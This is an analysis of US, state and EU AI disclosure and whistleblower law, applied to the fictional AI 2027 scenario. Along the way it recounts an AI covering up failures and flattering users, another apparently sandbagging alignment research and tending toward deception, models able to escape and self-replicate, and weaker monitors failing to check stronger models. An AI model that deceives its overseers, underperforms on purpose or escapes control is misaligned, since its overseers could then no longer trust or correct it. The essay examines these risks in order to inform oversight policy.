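California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It forbids AI developers to retaliate against certain employees who report concerns. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and keep the person who made the report informed about the investigation.

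The law protects reports to the state's Attorney General, to federal authorities and to people inside the company with the power to act, but not leaks to newspapers. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI, quoted by Nolan, knows of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations either, and thinks there probably shouldn't be one. So if the dismissed researchers had shared confidential material with such a group, they would probably have had no whistleblower protection, even if their motives were good.

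SB 53 also protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In OpenBrain's silo, that would mean the 10 alignment researchers, the 15 people who test for dangerous capabilities and perhaps some of the 25 in security, monitoring and control. The 140 people on the capabilities team, who know best how fast research is going, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

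A protected report may not reach the public. SB 53 exempts these reports from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Attorney General will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about them. A report would inform a few state officials, but the disclosure lag would continue unless they acted. A report to a federal authority might do even less in AI 2027, where the executive branch already knows about OpenBrain's models and wants to keep them secret.

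A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would help more with that problem. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who report AI dangers or security failures to regulators, their employers or members of Congress. OpenBrain's silo includes nobody from Congress, which reacts more strongly after the leak than any other institution. Under such a law, an OpenBrain researcher could have reported Agent-3's cover-ups to a member of Congress in April. But public disclosure would still depend on the researcher choosing to report them and the member choosing to make the report public.

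### Insiders alongside a reporting duty

Even honest insiders can be wrong, as some Anthropic employees were about Mythos Preview's supposed discoveries. A memo written in alarm could contain a similar error about misalignment, and a newspaper would have little way to check it. The leaker also decides alone what is safe to publish. Someone trying to prove that a model is dangerous may hand over a description of its design, which a rival or a foreign government would want.

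A reporting duty works better than leaks because it can require results from every test, including the reassuring ones, while leaving out weights and training methods. It also produces regular reports, so outsiders can compare one month with the next instead of relying on a single document from the worst week.

Even under a disclosure rule, a company can leave things out of its reports, and its employees are the people most likely to notice. This is the best reason to protect them, whatever other rules exist. The possibility of a leak can also restrain people even if no leak happens, as it helps to restrain the Oversight Committee in AI 2027's slowdown ending.

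Legally, too, protecting insiders is a good way to enforce a disclosure rule but a poor substitute for one. The Right to Warn signatories point out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worry them are not yet regulated. If no law requires OpenBrain to disclose a superhuman coder, an employee who reveals it is exposing something the company was entitled to keep secret. If the law does require disclosure, the same employee can report a violation to the authorities without proving that the model is about to cause a catastrophe.

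## What the story's public would have learned under disclosure rules

AI 2027 mentions no law that would make OpenBrain tell the public about its internal models. A disclosure law could have changed the story at three main points: the January 2027 finding that Agent-2 could survive and copy itself if it escaped, the superhuman coder in March, and the September memo on Agent-4. The law's effect at each point would depend on whether it applied, who got the information and how soon, and whether the public ever saw it.

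Replaying the plot under disclosure rules assumes that OpenBrain would run the same tests and get the same results. This assumption favors the case for the rules, because a company required to disclose its results would have an incentive to avoid tests that might embarrass it.

### Announcing capabilities

Under the rule that Ball and Kokotajlo proposed in 2024, a company would tell the public when it first observed a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. If OpenBrain's plan lists the ability to survive and spread without human help, the rule would apply in January, and the public would learn that an American company has a model that might be able to break into other servers and hide there. In the original story, nobody tells the public about the escape tests.

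The announcement would increase the risk of theft. China would learn nothing new, because it already has spies among the few people who know what Agent-2 can do. But in AI 2027, Russia also tries to steal Agent-2 and fails because it started too late. From a public statement in January, Russia and any capable criminal group would learn that OpenBrain had something worth stealing, at a time when its security could not keep out a determined state.

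In March the rule applies again if the plan lists automated coding or automated AI research. People would then hear about the superhuman coder four months before they could try Agent-3-mini. But OpenBrain could leave out its progress multiplier and the number of copies it was running, and outsiders could learn much more about what was coming from those figures.

The September memo is different because it concerns what Agent-4 may be trying to do, while the rule covers capabilities. The rule could still require OpenBrain to announce that Agent-4 is a better AI researcher than any human, in which case the public would hear of the model about a month before the leak. But OpenBrain could comply fully without mentioning the noise tests or the signs that Agent-4 was dwelling on deception. The announcement might even mislead people, who would read about a brilliant new AI researcher without knowing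 that OpenBrain's safety team wanted the company to stop using it.

### Evidence about a model's goals

Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal in TIME to publish safety cases would have come closer to revealing what was in the memo, because a safety case would ideally explain how an internal model will pursue its intended goals. OpenBrain would have had trouble writing one as early as April.

By then OpenBrain's safety team has deliberately trained some models to be misaligned, to see whether its methods can correct them. The methods fail on the worst examples, which behave well during training and testing and very differently afterwards. The team's checks on Agent-3 are inconclusive. The public would have learned from an honest safety case in the spring that OpenBrain might be unable to recognise a scheming model.

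OpenBrain would probably have argued that Agent-3 was safe anyway, because weaker AIs, including Agent-2, were monitoring its work. In September its less worried staff use the same argument about Agent-4, with Agent-3 as the monitor. Outside critics would have had five months to examine this argument before anything important depended on it. They could have pointed out that people need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, and that the monitoring would get worse if each new model surpassed the one monitoring it.

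A safety case that OpenBrain published in April and never revised would not mention the September tests. The company would have to update it whenever important new evidence appeared, as Kokotajlo proposed in 2025.

His other proposal that year, access for ten thousand outside researchers, would have helped more with Agent-3 than with Agent-4. Researchers who sent Agent-3 enough requests would probably have noticed its flattery and its habit of covering up failures. But the evidence in the memo came from adding noise to copies of Agent-4 and reading its internal activity, and outsiders can't do either just by sending requests. They would need access to the model's inner workings, or the right to have OpenBrain run tests for them.

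### The laws of California and New York

OpenBrain falls under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and has stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Training Agent-1 alone takes about 40 times that much computing, and OpenBrain earns $35 billion in 2026.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, the month OpenBrain tests Agent-2.

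The table compares the reports these laws require with what Ball and Kokotajlo proposed.

| Rule | January: Agent-2 could survive an escape | March: the superhuman coder | September: the memo on Agent-4 | Does the public hear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of major capabilities | Applies if the safety plan lists the ability | Applies if the safety plan lists the ability | Covers Agent-4's research ability, but not the memo | Yes |
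| Published safety case | Applies | Applies | Applies if OpenBrain has to keep it up to date | Yes, with redactions |
| State reports on risk from internal use | Officials hear by about April | Officials hear by about June, if OpenBrain sees a catastrophic risk | Officials hear by about December | No |
| California incident report | Does not apply | Does not apply | Might apply, within 15 days | Not in any identifiable form |
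| New York incident report | Does not apply | Does not apply | More likely to apply, within 72 hours | Not in any identifiable form |

Both states require a public report on a model's catastrophic risks only when the developer deploys the model, which they define as making it available to a third party. OpenBrain uses almost the same definition to keep the UK's AI Security Institute uninformed. It would not have to publish such a report on Agent-2 or Agent-4, which it never releases, or on Agent-3 in March.

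Unlike OpenBrain's promise to the UK, the two laws also cover internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The summary goes to California's Office of Emergency Services or to an office in New York's Department of Financial Services.

The January finding belongs in such a summary. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one of several ways, including by escaping its developer's control.

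The March milestone, the superhuman coder, fits the disclosure rules less well. The other dangers they list are expert help with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks or serious crimes that an AI commits with no meaningful human supervision. Automating AI research is not listed, so OpenBrain would have to report on the coder only if it concluded that the coder made a listed danger more likely, for instance by speeding up research until nobody could control the next model.

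Only a few officials outside the silo would read these summaries. California exempts them from its public records law and requires its emergency office to show them only to staff with a specific need to know. The office may pass incident reports to state legislators, the governor and the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries. New York's office may share its summaries with other government bodies, but they are also exempt from public disclosure.

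Three months is also a long time in the story, where a wait of that length between March and June would keep 12 to 30 months of algorithmic progress from the public. A summary of the September findings might not arrive until December, when OpenBrain has superintelligence in the race ending.

Incident reports are faster, and the definition of an incident is close to what the memo describes. In both states, a developer must report when a model deceives it to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Agent-4 appears to be doing alignment research badly on purpose, which could well qualify.

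However, OpenBrain could argue that California's 15 days had not begun. They begin when the developer discovers an incident, and the company could say it had only a suspicion, since the strongest evidence comes from tests and its leaders consider all of the evidence circumstantial. The New York State Senate chose stricter wording, under which the 72 hours can begin once a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The memo might well meet that standard. At Agent-4's multiplier of 50, OpenBrain would make about five months' worth of algorithmic progress before it had to report under the 72-hour deadline, and about two years' worth under the 15-day one.

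The theft of Agent-2 in February would not be an incident in either state unless it led to death or injury.

New York's law might not apply to Agent-4. It covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and OpenBrain's staff work in San Francisco. New York also dropped a requirement for third-party audits that had been in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

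The public would eventually get some information from incident reports. From 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, the offices must produce yearly reports with anonymised, combined information about incidents. A report on Agent-4 from September 2027 would probably appear in January 2028 as part of a total, three months after newspapers printed the memo. New York's office can also make rules requiring companies to publish more. It could use this power to make incident reports public, although the law lets it consider trade secrets and national security.

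Under SB 53, the public would have learned more in July, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini. The company would have had to publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, including how much outside evaluators were involved. Unless OpenBrain redacted this finding, people would have learned that the model could give amateurs dangerous help with biological weapons. In August, OpenBrain lets allied governments use copies of Agent-3. If this counts as deployment to a third party, the company would have had to publish a report on Agent-3 too.

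The penalties would be small for OpenBrain. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, which OpenBrain earns in about 15 minutes. New York can fine up to $3 million for a repeat offence, which is about 45 minutes of OpenBrain's revenue.

### Europe and Congress

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, and a voluntary code of practice helps developers comply. OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there, and a duty to report before launch does little about a model the company never intends to launch. Where European law applies, companies must disclose information directly to regulators, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes. European officials might have learned something about Agent-3-mini before July if OpenBrain planned to sell it in Europe, but they would probably have heard nothing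 about Agent-2 in January or the memo in September.

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three major AI bills, none of which had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. This would not affect Agent-2 or Agent-4, which OpenBrain did not release, and if officials refused to approve Agent-3-mini, the public would know even less than in the story. Like MONITOR, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations to check models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal as well as external deployment,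 so they would examine Agent-2, Agent-3 and Agent-4 before OpenBrain used them. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so if Congress passed it on 1 January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, nine months after the leak.

A narrower proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, is aimed at what happens in March. Rep. Whitesides's office says the bill would direct a federal centre, CAISI, to monitor how AI systems develop later models by themselves. CAISI might have noticed that OpenBrain's research was speeding up, but the federal government already knows a lot about OpenBrain's models in the story, so the bill would make the most difference if CAISI published its findings.

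Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force, without waiting for Congress, gave frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. A real OpenBrain should therefore have an auditor by the time it tests Agent-2. Whether the public learned the results would depend on what the auditor was free to publish.

### If OpenBrain writes its own thresholds

OpenBrain could easily write a safety plan that never required it to announce anything. The plan could set the threshold for automated AI research at a model that can do the research without people. Agent-3 would not meet that threshold in March, because OpenBrain still needs human engineers to manage the copies. It would still not meet it in June, when research is moving ten times as fast as it would without AI, because the pace would halve if the people left. For escaped models, the plan could set the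 threshold at surviving for months. In January, the safety team has doubts about how well an escaped Agent-2 would do as the weeks went by, so OpenBrain could truthfully say that Agent-2 had not reached the threshold.

California and New York leave the thresholds to the companies too. Each large developer must publish a framework that describes how it defines and assesses them. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. If OpenBrain raised its thresholds in January to avoid an announcement, outsiders could ask why by February. But the 30-day rule wouldn't help if the thresholds had been too high from the start.

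This weakness has become a common complaint. Representative Sara Jacobs objected that "the companies write their own rules" when she announced the outline of the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups said companies had not been fully transparent about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups wanted the government to set the safety standards.

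Legislators could do the same for disclosure. A law might require an announcement once AI had tripled the pace of a company's algorithmic progress, which Agent-2 does in January, but companies would dispute the measurement. A more practical law would require an announcement if a model passed a threshold on any one of several measures, such as test scores or the share of experiments that AIs design and run themselves.

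### If the government classifies the results

In February, defence officials decide that Agent-2's hacking ability would give America a critical advantage in cyberwarfare. This gives the government a strong reason to keep the results secret, and the state laws could do little to stop it. California's SB 53 allows companies to redact their published documents for reasons of national security. It also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with the federal government, and OpenBrain has such a contract with the Department of Defense. The administration might also challenge the laws themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes an executive order from President Trump that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and says California's and New York's could be prime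 targets.

The January announcement is the least likely to be classified, because the duty to disclose begins when OpenBrain first observes the capability, and the company doesn't present Agent-2 to the government until February. By March, military and intelligence staff have joined its security team. The timing would help less if the announcement went through the federal AI Safety Institute, as Ball and Kokotajlo would allow, because the White House could then delay or stop it.

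A federal disclosure law would need to specify which facts officials may not classify. Otherwise they could classify a superhuman coder's existence as a military secret, along with the details of how it attacks computers. Regular reports would also make secrecy easier to notice. If OpenBrain had published test results every month and stopped in March, reporters and members of Congress would have wanted to know why.

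### If the public does not believe it

By July in the story, the public can use Agent-3-mini but still disagrees about what it means. Some commentators celebrate, while others list what the model still can't do. AI Futures Project calls the public conversation "confused and chaotic". A short statement about an AI the public can't use is unlikely to settle an argument that continues even when people can use a very capable one. Only a quarter of Americans approve of OpenBrain, and many of the rest might take a warning from the company as an advertisement.

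Kokotajlo replies that disclosure would let far more people see the evidence. Those people would not have to convince everyone. An announcement in January would have given OpenBrain's rivals and sympathetic members of Congress a reason to press for regulation six months earlier than in the story. When Congress sees the memo in October, it issues subpoenas even though the public debate is as heated as ever.

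His reply supports safety cases and outside access much more strongly than it supports announcements, which give scientists almost nothing to examine. Even with more to examine, scientists might not agree. OpenBrain's own researchers can see all the evidence on Agent-4 and still disagree about it.

### What could have changed the October vote

The vote would probably have gone the same way under current laws alone. A few state officials would have known about Agent-2 by the spring, and perhaps about the memo in September. They could not have told the public, and neither state's law gives them the power to stop OpenBrain from using a model.

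Capability announcements would have done more, giving Congress nine months' warning. The government might then have set up its Oversight Committee in the spring, before OpenBrain depended on Agent-4. But in October the committee would still have faced the same uncertain evidence, and DeepCent would still have been two months behind. The two endings differ by two votes out of ten, so stronger evidence might well have changed the outcome.

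In the slowdown ending, that evidence appears only after the vote, with Agent-4's copies isolated and outside specialists at work. The combination most likely to change the vote would bring such specialists in much earlier. It would have three parts:

1. Thresholds written into law, with a public announcement within days of a model's meeting one.
2. A public safety case for every model in internal use, which the company must update when it finds evidence of deception.
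3. Outside investigators who can study a model's inner workings and require tests, including tests on isolated copies.

Under these rules, the investigators would have started work on Agent-2 in January and seen the doubts about Agent-3 in April. When the noise tests alarmed the safety team in September, the investigators could have immediately demanded that OpenBrain isolate some of Agent-4's copies. They would then have had about a month before the vote to catch Agent-4 in a contradiction. They might have failed, since Agent-4 is better at AI research than any of them, but they would have had a much better chance than ten alignment researchers who could only ask the company to stop.

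The investigators' access matters most for the vote, because the committee already knows what Agent-4 can do and needs to know whether to trust it. Public disclosure matters because the White House supports OpenBrain. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary order an emergency halt almost immediately after it became law, but a Secretary who serves this President would be unlikely to use that power in response to a confidential report. If the safety case were public and the investigators could publish their findings, Congress and America's allies could press for a halt before the committee voted.
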